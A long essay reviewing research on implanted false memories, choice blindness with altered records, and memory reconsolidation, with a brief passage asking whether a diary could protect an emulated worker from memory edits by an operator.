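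The experiment also gave people little reason to be suspicious. As Szojka and colleagues point out, the story supposedly came from a trusted relative, followed true stories that the participant could confirm, and had no consequences for the participant. Murphy and colleagues did not ask those who remembered the event whether they also believed it happened, because the question might have made them wonder. Some participants may also have had doubts they didn't mention. *Unringing the bell* reports a survey taken a few days after the second interview, which asked whether people had exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer when discussing getting lost, defined as saying things they knew or suspected were untrue. Of those who responded, 5% said they definitely had and 12% said they probably had.

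The results were very different at the end of the second interview, when the interviewer revealed that one of the four stories was made up and asked which one. In the replication, 85% correctly chose the story about getting lost, as did 19 of 24 people (79%) in the original study.

Some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. Suppose a fraction *p* of people can tell which story is false and everyone else picks one of the four at random. The share of correct answers is then *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. Setting this equal to 0.85 gives *p* = (0.85 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.80. The same correction lowers the original result from 79% to 72%.

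Around four in five people could apparently identify the false story when prompted, and nobody reported it unprompted. But a person can choose correctly without noticing anything wrong with the false memory. One of Loftus and Pickrell's subjects remembered the elderly lady who helped her as "heavy-set and older" and nice, and rated the memory's clarity 4 out of 10. When she had to choose the false event, she ruled out the others. She knew that one pet had run up the chimney, that a cat had been killed and that burglars had robbed the family, "so it had to be that mall one". She then said that she totally remembered walking around the dressing rooms looking for her mother.

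A rough calculation shows that elimination alone could account for most of the observed 85% accuracy, without anyone using a cue from the false memory itself. Participants in the replication said they remembered 75% of the true events. If each true event had an independent 75% chance of being remembered, 42% of people would remember all three and could name the false one with certainty. Another 42% would remember two and have an even chance of choosing correctly between the remaining stories, and most of the rest would have a one-in-three chance. Overall, 68% would choose correctly. With the researchers' more generous count, in which participants remembered 87% of the true events, the figure rises to 82%.

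Murphy and colleagues also suspect that elimination helped. Relatives were supposed to avoid well-worn family stories, but many of the true events were such stories, which made them easy to rule out. But Chris had given one of his true memories the lowest possible clarity rating, so elimination would have pointed him towards that memory and away from the mall. The method also depends on having a short list, because someone who learns only that one memory from their whole life is false cannot confirm all the others.

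The 85% also covers everyone in the study, including the majority who never formed a false memory. People who don't remember getting lost will find it easy to identify that story as the fake one. Murphy and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the people who did form a false memory, which is the figure that matters most. They say only that many of these people chose correctly.

The totals do set a lower limit. Since 85% of the 123 people chose correctly, at most 19 chose wrongly. Even if all 19 were among the 43 whom the researchers credited with a false memory, the other 24 (56%) chose correctly. Correcting for guesses lowers that limit to 41%, so the true figure is between 41% and 100%. The totals set no lower limit for the 17 people who said they remembered getting lost, because all 17 could have chosen wrongly.

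### How often implantation works

Other researchers have implanted memories of various events. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews many of these studies, and the table combines some of its figures with those from the two mall studies. In both photograph studies, the experimenters edited a real childhood picture of the participant into the scene. The table's percentages include partial memories.

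| Suggested event | People | False memories at first interview | False memories at last interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting lost in a mall (1995) | 24 | 25% | 25% |
| Getting lost in a shopping centre (2023) | 123 | 19.5% | 35% |
| A clown at a birthday party, or a night in hospital (1995) | 20 | 0% | 20% |
| Spilling punch at a wedding, or one of two other mishaps (1995) | 51 | 0% | 25% |
| A hot-air balloon ride, with a doctored photograph (2002) | 20 | 35% | 50% |
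| A Viking ship ride, with a doctored photograph (2023) | 20 | 20% | 40% |

In every study except the first, more people reported a false memory at the end than at the beginning. Murphy and colleagues link the rise to imagination, because their interviewers encouraged people who remembered nothing to picture how the event might have gone. People who imagine doing something often become more confident that they did it. However, of the 18 participants in the replication who reported a memory in the first survey, ten said at the end that they did not remember the event.

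Published rates of false memory in healthy young adults ran from 0% to 65%, but they are hard to compare because each team defined it differently. Some accepted a statement such as "I remember", others required details beyond the suggestion, and others used participants' own ratings. Scoboria and colleagues therefore rescored 423 original transcripts from eight studies using one scheme. They called this a mega-analysis because it pools individual records, while a meta-analysis combines only summary results.

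Raters used seven criteria: whether the person accepted the suggestion, added details to it, described mental images, told a coherent story, showed emotion, said that they remembered, and never rejected the event. By this standard, 30.4% of people had a false memory, and another 23% accepted the event to some degree. The rate of false memories reached 46.1% when the suggestion included details from the person's own life, the interviewer had the person imagine the event, and there was no photograph of it.

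The best-known outlier is a 2015 study by Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter. They told students that, between the ages of 11 and 14, they had committed a theft or an assault that led to contact with the police. The interviewers used long silences, social pressure and guided imagery, and implied that they knew more about the event. After three interviews, Shaw and Porter concluded that 70% of these students had rich false memories of the crime.

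Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2018) thought this figure mixed memories with beliefs, the same problem that inflated the first count in the Pim Fortuyn study. According to Drouin and colleagues, when Wade and colleagues rescored the data, the rate fell to 30% under one established scheme and 26% under the scheme used in the mega-analysis. Untrained readers also judged that about 30% of the students really remembered the crime. These rates are in line with the other studies, although it is still striking that a quarter of students could remember a crime they never committed.

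People accept some false events much more readily than others. The 0% at the bottom of the published range came from a 1997 study by Pezdek, Finger and Hodge, in which siblings tried to convince adults of having received an enema as children. Szojka and colleagues describe a later experiment by Pezdek and Hodge in which most of the children, aged five to 12, accepted neither of two false events. Those who accepted one were far more likely to remember getting lost in a mall than having an enema.

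People do not search their memories for an event that they think could not have happened. They start to imagine it only once they accept that it might have happened, and they can then mistake the imagined images for memories. Scoboria and colleagues note that low plausibility makes false memories rarer without ruling them out, and that experimenters have managed to make unlikely events seem more plausible. The balloon and the Viking ship were unusual childhood outings, but after seeing a convincing photograph, many students accepted that they might have happened. An event that fits well with the rest of a person's life would not raise this doubt.

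### The dispute over counting

Murphy and colleagues published their transcripts, and in 2024 two critics, Andrews and Brewin, used them in *Lost in the Mall?* to examine the accounts of the 43 people with supposed false memories. They divided the story into six core details: the person was about five, got lost for an extended time, was in the shopping place named, cried, got help from an older woman, and returned to the family.

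The 43 participants explicitly recalled an average of 1.47 of the six details. Those with full memories averaged 2.7, those with partial memories averaged about 1.1, and no one recalled more than four. *New research interrogates implanting and judgements of false memory* (2025), a summary of the work by Royal Holloway, adds that 30% of the group recalled none of the details with any confidence. The most serious problem for the original count is that 20% of people with full memories and 58% of those with partial ones did not explicitly recall getting lost.

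About half of the 43 also described something that may really have happened to them, such as getting lost in a different shop. Andrews and Brewin quote some of them in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*. One participant said getting lost in the shop had been "a regular occurrence" but did not really remember the suggested occasion. Another was unsure whether the memory was "completely constructed" or real. The article does not say whether this second remark came before the interviewer revealed the deception. If it did, it is the closest anyone in the study got to noticing unprompted that a memory was false.

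Andrews and Brewin then applied stricter rules. They excluded people whose experiences might have been true, required a minimum of core details, and considered whether participants themselves said they remembered. That left five of the 123 participants, or 4%.

A group including Wade and Loftus replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* (2025) that this standard was too strict. They argue that if remembering is reconstruction, false memories should contain pieces of real ones, along with general knowledge and speculation. Someone who got lost in one shop, but now remembers it happening in another with an elderly woman who never existed, has a false memory built from a true one. They add that even a low rate of false memories could matter in practice.

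Murphy and Greene (2025), in *Who Got Lost in the Mall?*, criticise the list of details. According to Drouin and colleagues' summary of their reply, none of the people with full memories mentioned being five, which people don't usually bring up when they talk about their childhood. The list also gives the name of the shopping centre as much weight as the fact of getting lost, and counting details doesn't measure how vivid the account was. Murphy and Greene deny that there is a single rate of false memories. They point out that their own procedure was mild, with two short conversations, while a therapist or a relative might discuss a false event with someone for months.

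Neither count is very precise. Researchers measure agreement between raters with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Szojka and colleagues give 0.8, or sometimes 0.7, as the usual standard for reliable coding. Kappa was 0.60 in the replication and as low as 0.49 for some judgements in the reanalysis. Szojka and colleagues doubt that a new team applying the same rules would reproduce either result.

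The criticism about the missing central detail seems the hardest to answer. Someone who doesn't remember getting lost doesn't seem to have a false memory of getting lost, even if they clearly picture a kind old lady. By Andrews and Brewin's percentages, this applies to about 21 of the 43. Removing only those people would leave 22 participants, or 18% of the sample, which is close to the 14% who said they remembered the event. Excluding everyone with a similar real experience is harder to justify, because some of them may have been comparing the story with a real memory, while others may have been blending the two. For this procedure, 10% to 20% is probably a better estimate than either 4% or 35%.

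Some results come from participants' own answers and so do not depend on the scoring. Fourteen percent said they remembered the false event, 52% said they only believed it had happened, and 85% picked out the false story. However the responses are scored, a few people came to remember an event that their relatives said had never happened, many more came to believe it had happened, and no one accused the researchers of making it up.

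But the count does affect how much we can learn from the experiment about noticing. If 43 people had false memories and none voiced a suspicion, the true rate of voicing one is unlikely to be above 7%. If only five had false memories, the true rate could be as high as 45%, and we can't tell how many of the five picked the right story afterwards. The evidence that people fail to suspect a planted belief is therefore fairly strong, since it comes from 64 people who held one, but for a memory as full and vivid as Chris's it comes from only a handful of cases.

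## Do people notice when a record of their own earlier answers is changed?

In the mall studies, the false story came from a relative. Someone who doubts such a story can check it against a diary or an old statement of their own, and most people would trust their own words over anyone else's. To find out what happens when someone has changed that record, psychologists have secretly altered people's choices and answers and handed them back. People often fail to notice and accept the altered version as their own, which psychologists call choice blindness.

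### The swapped photographs

The name "choice blindness" comes from Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then laid both photographs face down, slid the chosen one across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to slide over the rejected photograph instead.

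Two people saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. The other 118 received 354 swapped faces and noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even when the two faces looked quite different and people could take as long as they liked to choose, they noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions and finally described the trick. Anyone who then claimed to have noticed it could look through the pictures and pick out the swapped ones. People caught at most 26% of the swaps, counting every kind of detection. If the interviewer had asked only whether anything seemed odd, the interviews would have added just one detection to the original 46. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice such a trick if someone tried it on them.

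People explained the swapped choices as confidently and in as much detail as the real ones. Some of their reasons could only apply to the face in their hand, such as liking a woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Like some brain-injured patients, these volunteers were inventing reasons without knowing it. But other volunteers praised the smile of a woman who wasn't smiling, so they apparently still remembered something about the face they had chosen.

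The effect also occurs beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that when experimenters switched the jam or tea people had just chosen, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

### Altered witness reports

People have little reason to remember which of two strangers they found more attractive, but a witness to a crime has more reason to remember what happened, and the record can be compared with a correct answer. In 2016, Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published two online experiments in which they altered witnesses' reports.

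*Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015) describes an experiment in which students watched a slideshow of a man stealing a woman's wallet. They then answered ten questions, such as how tall the thief was, on 15-point scales. About 15 minutes later, they saw their answers again, with three of them moved by four points. Someone who had put the thief's height at 5 feet 10 inches might now read 6 feet. Cochran asked a follow-up question about each altered answer to make sure the students took it in. After another break, they answered the original ten questions again.

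On average, the altered answers moved about one point towards the alteration, while the unaltered answers did not shift overall. When people changed an altered answer, they moved it towards the false version 82% of the time.

How many students noticed depends heavily on what counts as noticing. Of the 165 in the analysis, seven (4%) mentioned something related to the alterations when asked whether anything had seemed odd. The figure rises to 36% if it includes everyone who reported anything odd or picked the study's true purpose from a list of four. That is almost certainly too high, because 24% picked the true purpose, about as many as would have by guessing (25%).

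Cochran told half of the students that the answers came from another participant. The altered answers influenced these students at least as much as they influenced those who thought the answers were their own, and slightly more on one of two measures. The study therefore gives little evidence that a false record is more persuasive because it seems to be one's own. Cochran suggests that some students who thought they were reading their own answers noticed the changes and resisted them.

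*(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) summarises the second experiment, in which people watched a man steal a car stereo and picked him out of a six-person line-up. Some of them then saw a different member of the line-up, presented as their choice, and over half failed to notice. When they saw the line-up again, 54% of those who had missed the swap picked someone new, compared with 13% of those who had noticed.

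Part of that gap may come from differences in memory, since people who barely remember a face are more likely both to miss a swap and to change their minds. But most of those who changed their minds picked the face the experimenters had falsely presented as their earlier choice. If they had chosen at random among the five other faces, only about a fifth would have picked it.

Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017), in *Self-delivered misinformation*, tried a similar alteration face to face, in a misinformation experiment with a film, false information and a memory test. Fifty-four people watched a four-minute film of a kidnapping, then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements, such as "The older man wears glasses", on a 96-millimetre line. While they were busy, an experimenter peeled off a sticker carrying some of their answers and marked new ones on the scale underneath, altering three answers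 per person by an average of 56 millimetres. A second experimenter then read the altered answers aloud and asked the person to justify them.

People corrected 61% of the altered answers and accepted 39%. Almost three-quarters accepted at least one. Only eight of the 54 people (15%) suspected that someone had altered their answers, and five of those mentioned it only when questioned at the end. When the rest found a wrong answer, they usually blamed themselves rather than suspecting tampering. One apologised for having been "sloppy" and was fairly sure that the man had not hit the woman. Similarly, some people in the implantation studies rejected the false event but assumed that a relative had mixed them up with a sibling.

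Everyone then took a differently worded memory test. Where people had accepted an altered answer, their new answer moved towards the alteration 68% of the time, while only 19% of their unaltered answers changed. The 68% includes people who moved from "no" to "don't know", so some became unsure without adopting the false version. The test also came straight after the discussion, and some people may have wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. Stille and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because nearly everyone had been willing to contradict their supposed answers a few minutes earlier.

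### Noticing without saying so

Most of these studies count a change as unnoticed if the person says nothing about it. But telling an experimenter that your answers have changed can feel like an accusation, and someone who suspects a mistake may let it pass. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a study from the University of Tübingen, tested how often people suspect a change but don't mention it.

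In the first of its two experiments, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) had 41 people choose the more beautiful of two colour photographs on a computer. The computer swapped eight of their choices. People reported 56% of the swaps while explaining their choices. Afterwards, they learned about the swaps, looked through all the pairs and tried to pick out the swapped ones. They identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, and wrongly picked about 3% of the other pairs.

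This test prompted people to make an identification, so some may have worked out the answer only when they saw both photographs again. But at least 30 of the 41 had already mentioned the changes before the explanation, when asked whether they had noticed anything special. Ten people had said nothing during the task, and nine of them later said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

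The second experiment, like the 2005 study, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, and its results were less clear. The 23 participants reported 60% of the swaps at the time, but later picked out only 29% of those they hadn't reported. Poor memory for faces could explain much of the low second figure, since they also failed to pick out nearly half of the swaps they had reported.

We can roughly correct for forgetting. People picked out 53% of the swaps they had reported, 29% of the swaps they had not reported, and 9% of the pairs that the computer had not swapped. If they remembered the swaps they noticed but didn't report as well as the ones they reported, then they had noticed (29 − 9)/(53 − 9), or about 45%, of the unreported swaps. On that estimate, people missed about a fifth of all the swapped faces, about half as many as they failed to report.

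Participants' pupils also widened more for swapped pictures than for unswapped ones, even when they said nothing about the swap. Pupils widen with surprise, so the Tübingen team takes this as further evidence that people noticed swaps they didn't report. An earlier study attributed a similar result to mental effort, and pupil size alone cannot show whether someone was aware of the swap.

The low detection rates in older studies are therefore probably underestimates, though it is hard to know by how much. The Tübingen participants encountered eight swaps, compared with three in 2005, and could easily blame a faulty computer. A card trick is more convincing because pictures don't normally change while someone passes them across a table. There does not seem to be a meta-analysis of choice blindness that could account for these differences.

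### What makes people more likely to notice

People seem more likely to notice larger changes. In the kidnapping study, the alterations that people corrected averaged 60 millimetres, compared with 49 for those they accepted. An earlier survey of political opinions had found no such link, possibly because its alterations were smaller. The kidnapping study shows that people can miss changes even to central details, such as whether one of the men held a knife to the woman. It altered only central details, so it cannot show whether people notice changes to them more often than changes to minor ones.

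People also notice changes more often when the answer concerns something familiar or important to them. The Tübingen team cites a study in which children caught about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate, and others in which people with strong opinions caught more changes to their answers. But having a strong opinion is far from a guarantee of noticing. In a survey Cochran describes on moral and political questions, 69% of people accepted at least one reversed answer, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had just expressed.

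Confidence may affect whether people report a swap more than whether they notice it. In both Tübingen experiments, people reported more swaps when they had been more confident in their choice, but confidence had little or no clear effect on which swaps they could pick out afterwards.

How often people notice changes to their own earlier answers varies between studies. In one study, experimenters altered people's answers about their past misconduct, for example by changing "never" to "sometimes" for shoplifting. People missed 10% of these changes according to Stille and colleagues, or 15% according to Cochran and colleagues. But the experimenter had left the room with the questionnaires for ten minutes, which may have made people suspicious. When another group saw their altered answers a week later, 36% failed to notice. In a study of psychological symptoms, 63% of people accepted higher ratings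 than they had given, and a week later they rated those symptoms as worse than the ones the experimenters had not altered.

Delay also matters for line-ups. In-Mind's *It's your choice!* describes an experiment in which 36 of 37 witnesses noticed when the experimenters swapped their choice. In preliminary results from 30 people, witnesses missed 35% of swaps made 48 hours after the choice. The near-perfect score without a delay is hard to reconcile with Cochran's line-up experiment, where over half of the witnesses missed the swap in a single online session. Meeting the experimenter in person may have made people pay more attention, but neither experiment tested this.

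Noticing one swap can make people more alert to the next. Johansson and colleagues found this with faces, and the Tübingen participants reported more swaps as the experiment went on. In the kidnapping study, however, correcting one altered answer did not make people more likely to correct the next. This makes sense if they thought the altered answer was their own careless mistake, which would give them little reason to suspect that someone else was changing their answers.

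### Getting the original answer back

People who accept a false record have not necessarily lost the original memory. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, asked 88 people to rate how sympathetic 20 faces looked, from 1 to 10, and then moved three of each person's ratings by three points. People noticed 41% of the changes. After participants completed some questionnaires, the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings, without saying which, and asked people to recall their original ratings.

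Participants gave the altered rating only 3% of the time. They gave the exact original 46% of the time, the same as for unaltered ratings, and came within one point of it 85% of the time. Those who had missed a change did not do reliably worse than those who had noticed it. The false ratings still shifted people's answers slightly towards them.

This is encouraging evidence that people can recover after a warning, but the task made recovery unusually easy. The faces were on the screen, so people who had forgotten a rating could judge the face again and would probably reach a similar number. A witness who has forgotten whether a man wore glasses cannot work out the answer this way.

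### When a diary helps

It is ordinarily reasonable to trust an old record over a fading memory because, as Cochran points out, memories get worse with time while a written report stays the same. But people may keep trusting the report after someone has changed it. Scientific American connects the memory experiments with a case outside the laboratory, the 1989 Hillsborough disaster. Police altered 164 witness statements after that fatal crush at an English football ground.

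Even a genuine record can mislead if the person no longer remembers how it came about. Cochran and colleagues describe the case of Sheryl Hilde, who was shot while camping in Oregon in 2003. While she was in hospital, medicated and unable to speak, police used leading questions to get her to identify Samuel Lawson. She later did not remember that interview and could not pick Lawson out of a line-up. After reviewing her earlier answers, she came to believe that he was the gunman, though nobody can be sure what changed her memory. She testified that she "always knew it was him". A court convicted Lawson in 2005, but prosecutors dropped the charges in 2014.

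A diary would therefore give an emulation only limited protection. If an operator deletes an emulated worker's memory of refusing a job, the worker could discover the edit by reading a diary that still records the refusal. But an operator who can edit the worker's memory may also be able to edit a diary stored on the same computer to match, leaving the worker no mismatch to notice. Altering the diary alone might also mislead the worker, who could come to doubt an accurate memory.

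Even an accurate diary might not make the worker suspicious. Most people who found a wrong answer in the kidnapping study assumed that they had made a mistake on the form, and the worker might likewise assume that the diary entry was a mistake. The worker would have a better reason to suspect an edit if they knew that the operator could not change the diary. An outside organisation with a copy could also compare it with what the worker now remembers, even if the worker had noticed nothing.

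## Does recalling a memory open it to rewriting?

When researchers use a misleading question, a relative's story or an altered questionnaire, people can compare the false information with what they remember and reject it. Since the 1960s, some researchers have studied a method that might bypass this check. They remind an animal or a person of something learned earlier, then give a drug, an electric shock or a new task. If this really changes the stored memory, it is the closest thing to directly editing a memory that anyone has tried in people.

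### What is supposed to happen

A new memory is fragile at first. Over the next few hours the brain stabilises it, which requires neurons to make new proteins. This process is called consolidation, and neuroscientists long assumed that it happened only once. Reconsolidation theory holds that it can happen again:

1. A reminder reactivates a stored memory.
2. The memory becomes unstable for some hours, usually put at no more than six. During this time, a drug can weaken it or new information can alter it.
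3. The brain makes new proteins and stores the memory again, in whatever form it now has.

The best-known evidence comes from Nader, Schafe and LeDoux (2000), in *Fear memories require protein synthesis in the amygdala for reconsolidation after retrieval*. They trained rats to fear a signal that came with an electric shock. One day or 14 days later, they presented the signal again as a reminder. They then infused anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making proteins, into the part of the amygdala believed to store fear memories. On later tests, the rats no longer showed the fear. Rats that received the drug without a reminder stayed afraid, as did rats that received it six hours after the reminder.

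The loss also took time to appear. Elsey (2020), in *Fighting against fear*, notes that the memory still worked four hours after the reminder and failed only at later tests. This delay fits the theory, because a drug that blocks new proteins should stop the brain from storing the memory again without immediately harming the version in use.

The idea predates 2000. In 1968, Misanin, Miller and Lewis found that an electroconvulsive shock to the brain could make animals lose a learned fear if it came just after a reminder, but had no effect without one. In 1976, the psychiatrist Rubin reported trying this on 28 patients whose delusions, obsessions or other symptoms had resisted treatment. The patients brought on their symptoms and then received the shock while still awake. Rubin reported that they improved, some for as long as ten years. But Elsey notes that more controlled work published the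 same year cast doubt on whether a reminder made human memories vulnerable to shock.

The animal result is disputed too. *Appraising reconsolidation theory and its empirical validation* (Schroyens, Beckers and Luyten, 2022) lists two teams, one in 1969 and one in 2020, that gave animals a shock after a reminder and found no amnesia.

### Learning a second finger sequence

Anisomycin is not safe for people, so many human studies have used new learning in its place. In the most cited example, published in 2003, Walker and colleagues taught people to tap a short sequence of digits, such as 41342, on a keyboard. The next day, a group of 16 practised the sequence briefly and then learned a new one. On the third day, their accuracy on the old sequence was about 57% lower than during that practice. People who learned the new sequence without first practising the old one showed no such drop, and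 their performance on the old one improved.

Hardwicke, Taqi and Shanks (2016), in *Postretrieval new learning does not reliably induce human memory updating via reconsolidation*, repeated this experiment four times with 64 people in total. They used their own software the first time and the original team's software the second, then made the task harder in case it had been too easy to show an effect. On average, accuracy fell by less than 1%, and speed rose by about 4%.

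Hardwicke and colleagues also calculated that the accuracy scores from the four experiments were about 5.7 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Including an estimate of the original result lowers this ratio to about 2.1, which by itself is weak evidence against the effect. But an effect as large as 57% should have been obvious in at least one of the four experiments.

Three further experiments, with 48 people, used sequences that resembled phone numbers or passwords. On the third day, people who had recalled the old sequence before learning a new one scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Those who had not recalled it scored 0.49. The gap could be due to chance, but it is the opposite of the theory's prediction. It fits a lot of research showing that recalling something usually helps people remember it later.

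### Unlearning a fear

The most influential drug-free study of fear is by Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010), in *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*. On the first day, people saw two coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock to the wrist 38% of the time. Electrodes on the skin showed that they began to sweat slightly more when they saw that square. On the second day, they saw both squares repeatedly without any shocks until the difference in sweating disappeared, a procedure called extinction.

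Fear often returns after extinction. The usual explanation is that people learn the square is now safe but keep the memory that it was dangerous. Schiller and colleagues reasoned that if extinction took place while the fear memory was unstable, the new information would become part of that memory and the fear would not return. As a reminder, they showed 20 people the dangerous square once, then began extinction ten minutes later. Fear did not return in this group on the third day, but it did in the 23 people who had the reminder six hours before extinction and the 22 who had no reminder. About a year later, 19 of the 65 came back and received four shocks to revive the fear. It returned in the other groups but not in the eight people from the ten-minute group.

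Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, tried to repeat the critical part of this experiment. The journal had approved their plan and agreed to publish whatever the result. They planned to use the original paper's rules to exclude anyone who did not learn the fear or did not lose it during extinction. The journal's editors report in *The three R's of scientific integrity* (McIntosh and Chambers, 2020) that these rules would have excluded about three-quarters of the first 35 people, although the original paper had reported excluding only 8%.

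The original team had excluded about half of the people who enrolled, on what Schiller called "a judgment call" made after seeing data from the first or second day. People joined their groups on the second day, so exclusions made after seeing that day's results could make one group look better than another, even if nobody intended it. The team shared its data and later published a correction, but could not state rules that matched all its decisions.

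Using the closest rules available, Chalkia and colleagues tested 246 people to obtain 124 usable participants, 62 in each group. Fear returned in both groups. The extra skin response to the dangerous square rose by 0.21 units in people who had the reminder and by 0.16 in those who did not. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, allows for the reminder reducing the return of fear by at most about 0.06 units, a little over a third of the rise in the group without it. Schiller and colleagues had reported that the reminder blocked the return of fear completely, an effect well outside that range.

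A separate reanalysis applied four sets of exclusions to the original data. Only the original team's exclusions gave results resembling the published ones, and even with those, one of the critical comparisons was not statistically significant. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence for the effect.

Other laboratories have reported both successes and failures. Chalkia and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis that found a small to moderate benefit of the reminder in human fear studies but no significant benefit in animals. Larger effects tended to come from smaller samples, which can happen when small studies that find nothing go unpublished.

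A recent attempt to extend the method beyond fear also found little effect. In *The Use of Behavioral Reconsolidation Interference in Depressive Disorders*, Forster, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people word puzzles, most with impossibly short time limits, to make them feel helpless. The next day, one group briefly failed at arithmetic problems before starting to succeed, another succeeded throughout, and a third kept failing. If the brief failure had reopened the memory of helplessness, the successes that followed should have weakened it. But when everyone faced the word puzzles again on the third day, the groups showed no robust differences in behaviour, self-reports or brain activity.

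### A pill and a reminder

Propranolol is a common heart drug that blocks some of the effects of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in stress. In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) tested whether it could weaken a human fear memory. Sixty people learned that one of two spider pictures came with a shock. The next day, 20 took 40 milligrams of propranolol and then saw that picture again, 20 took a placebo and then saw it again, and 20 took propranolol but did not see it.

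To measure fear, the researchers played short bursts of loud noise and recorded how hard people blinked. People normally blink harder at a sudden noise when they are afraid. On the third day, those who had taken propranolol before seeing the picture blinked no harder during the dangerous picture than during the safe one. Further shocks did not bring the difference back. The other two groups remained afraid. Propranolol had not reduced startle on the day people took it, so it had not simply calmed them while they looked at the picture.

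The participants still knew which picture was dangerous. They rated how strongly they expected a shock each time a picture appeared, and propranolol did not change these ratings. Kindt and colleagues suggest that the drug disrupted a fear memory in the amygdala but left factual knowledge in the hippocampus intact.

Several studies from the same laboratory found a similar loss of fear, but it later had trouble repeating the result. In *Noradrenergic blockade of memory reconsolidation* (Bos, Beckers and Kindt, 2014), 44 people went through a similar three-day procedure, but propranolol before the reminder did not reduce their startle response. Their fear did not fade during ordinary extinction either, so something about the training may have made it unusually persistent, though the researchers could not explain why.

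*Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (2022) describes another failure by the Amsterdam laboratory to repeat its own result. The original study had suggested that propranolol works only if the reminder contains a certain amount of surprise. This time the drug had no clear effect, even with the supposedly ideal reminder. However, the comparison groups did not retain their fear as expected, so the result is hard to interpret.

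The Leuven dissertation *Persistent remembering and directed forgetting* (2020) tested propranolol, extinction and a demanding mental task after a reminder, and none of them weakened emotional memories. Propranolol reduced fear while it was active during extinction. Such a temporary effect on the body can look like a change in memory, which is a good reason to test people after the drug has worn off.

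Results in patients are also mixed. Schroyens and colleagues cite some trials in which people with phobias or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) benefited from a reminder combined with a drug such as propranolol, and others that found no benefit. Several of these trials had no placebo group. In one early trial, propranolol lowered patients' heart rate and sweating when they imagined their trauma, but did not significantly reduce their PTSD symptoms.

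### Objects from the wrong list

Learned fear and finger movements are different from memories of what happened on a particular day. A simple experiment on that kind of memory, published by Hupbach and colleagues in 2007, has fared better. People memorised a set of everyday objects, such as a balloon and a sock. Two days later, one group returned to the same room, where the experimenter asked them to describe what they had done there before. Another group went to a different place and had no reminder. Both groups then memorised a second set. After two more days, the reminded group was more likely to include objects from the second set when trying to recall the first.

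The mistakes appeared only after a delay. When people recalled the first set immediately after learning the second, the reminder made no difference. This fits the theory, since the new objects should become part of the old memory only once the brain has had time to store it again.

*The time window of reconsolidation* (Parks, Mohawk and colleagues, 2022) repeated both versions with 132 students, 22 in each group. In the delayed version, the reminder group made more of these mistakes than the group without a reminder, by about one standard deviation. The immediate version again showed no reliable difference. This is the clearest successful replication among the main human claims.

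It is less clear that reconsolidation caused the mistakes. The reminder group had learned both sets in the same room, so returning there for the test may have brought both to mind. People could then have confused the sets without any change to the original memory. People without a reminder also made more mistakes than a control group that never learned a second set, so some confusion occurred even without reactivation.

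The delay is harder for this explanation to account for, but not impossible. In 2011, Sederberg and colleagues proposed that people tested immediately can reject the newer objects because they remember seeing them that day, a clue that is less useful two days later. On this account, both sets of memories remain intact and the error comes from source monitoring. Parks and colleagues suggest testing this by making the two sets equally memorable, or by distracting people during the test so that they cannot easily check when they saw each object.

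Similar experiments have used people's own experiences. *Controlling unwanted memories*, a review, describes a study by St Jacques and Schacter in which people looked at photographs they had taken on a museum visit and then saw photographs from a different tour. The review cites the effect on their later memories as support for reconsolidation. But here too, people might remember both sets of photographs and confuse where each came from.

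A drug avoids that problem because it adds no new objects or photographs that people could confuse with the old ones. In *Post-retrieval noradrenergic activation impairs subsequent memory depending on cortico-hippocampal reactivation*, Heinbockel, Leicht and colleagues (2025) had about 60 people learn pairs of words and pictures. The next day, participants took a placebo, the stress hormone hydrocortisone, or yohimbine, which raises noradrenaline activity. They then saw half of the words and tried to recall the matching pictures. A day later, those who had taken yohimbine were worse at remembering pairs they had recalled correctly, but only if recalling those pairs had produced strong activity in memory-related brain areas. Hydrocortisone had no such effect.

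This is some of the best recent evidence that what happens after recall can make an ordinary memory harder to retrieve, but it does not show that the stored memory changed. The impairment did not depend on the brain reactivating the original memory trace, and Heinbockel and colleagues leave open whether a new memory formed during recall was getting in the way. Yohimbine raises noradrenaline activity and propranolol blocks it, yet researchers have credited both with weakening memories after a reminder. The drugs might affect fear and word pairs differently, but a theory that allows opposite treatments to have the same effect needs to specify when each should work.

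### Why the failures have not settled the question

When an experiment finds no effect, supporters of reconsolidation can argue that the memory never became unstable, perhaps because it was too old or too strong, or because the reminder was not surprising enough. Schroyens and colleagues accept that there is some evidence for each of these limits, but point out that the limits vary widely between studies. Some animal experiments found that memories could still become unstable three days after training but not seven. Others found a cut-off between seven and 14 days or between 21 and 56, and one found no decline even at 45 days.

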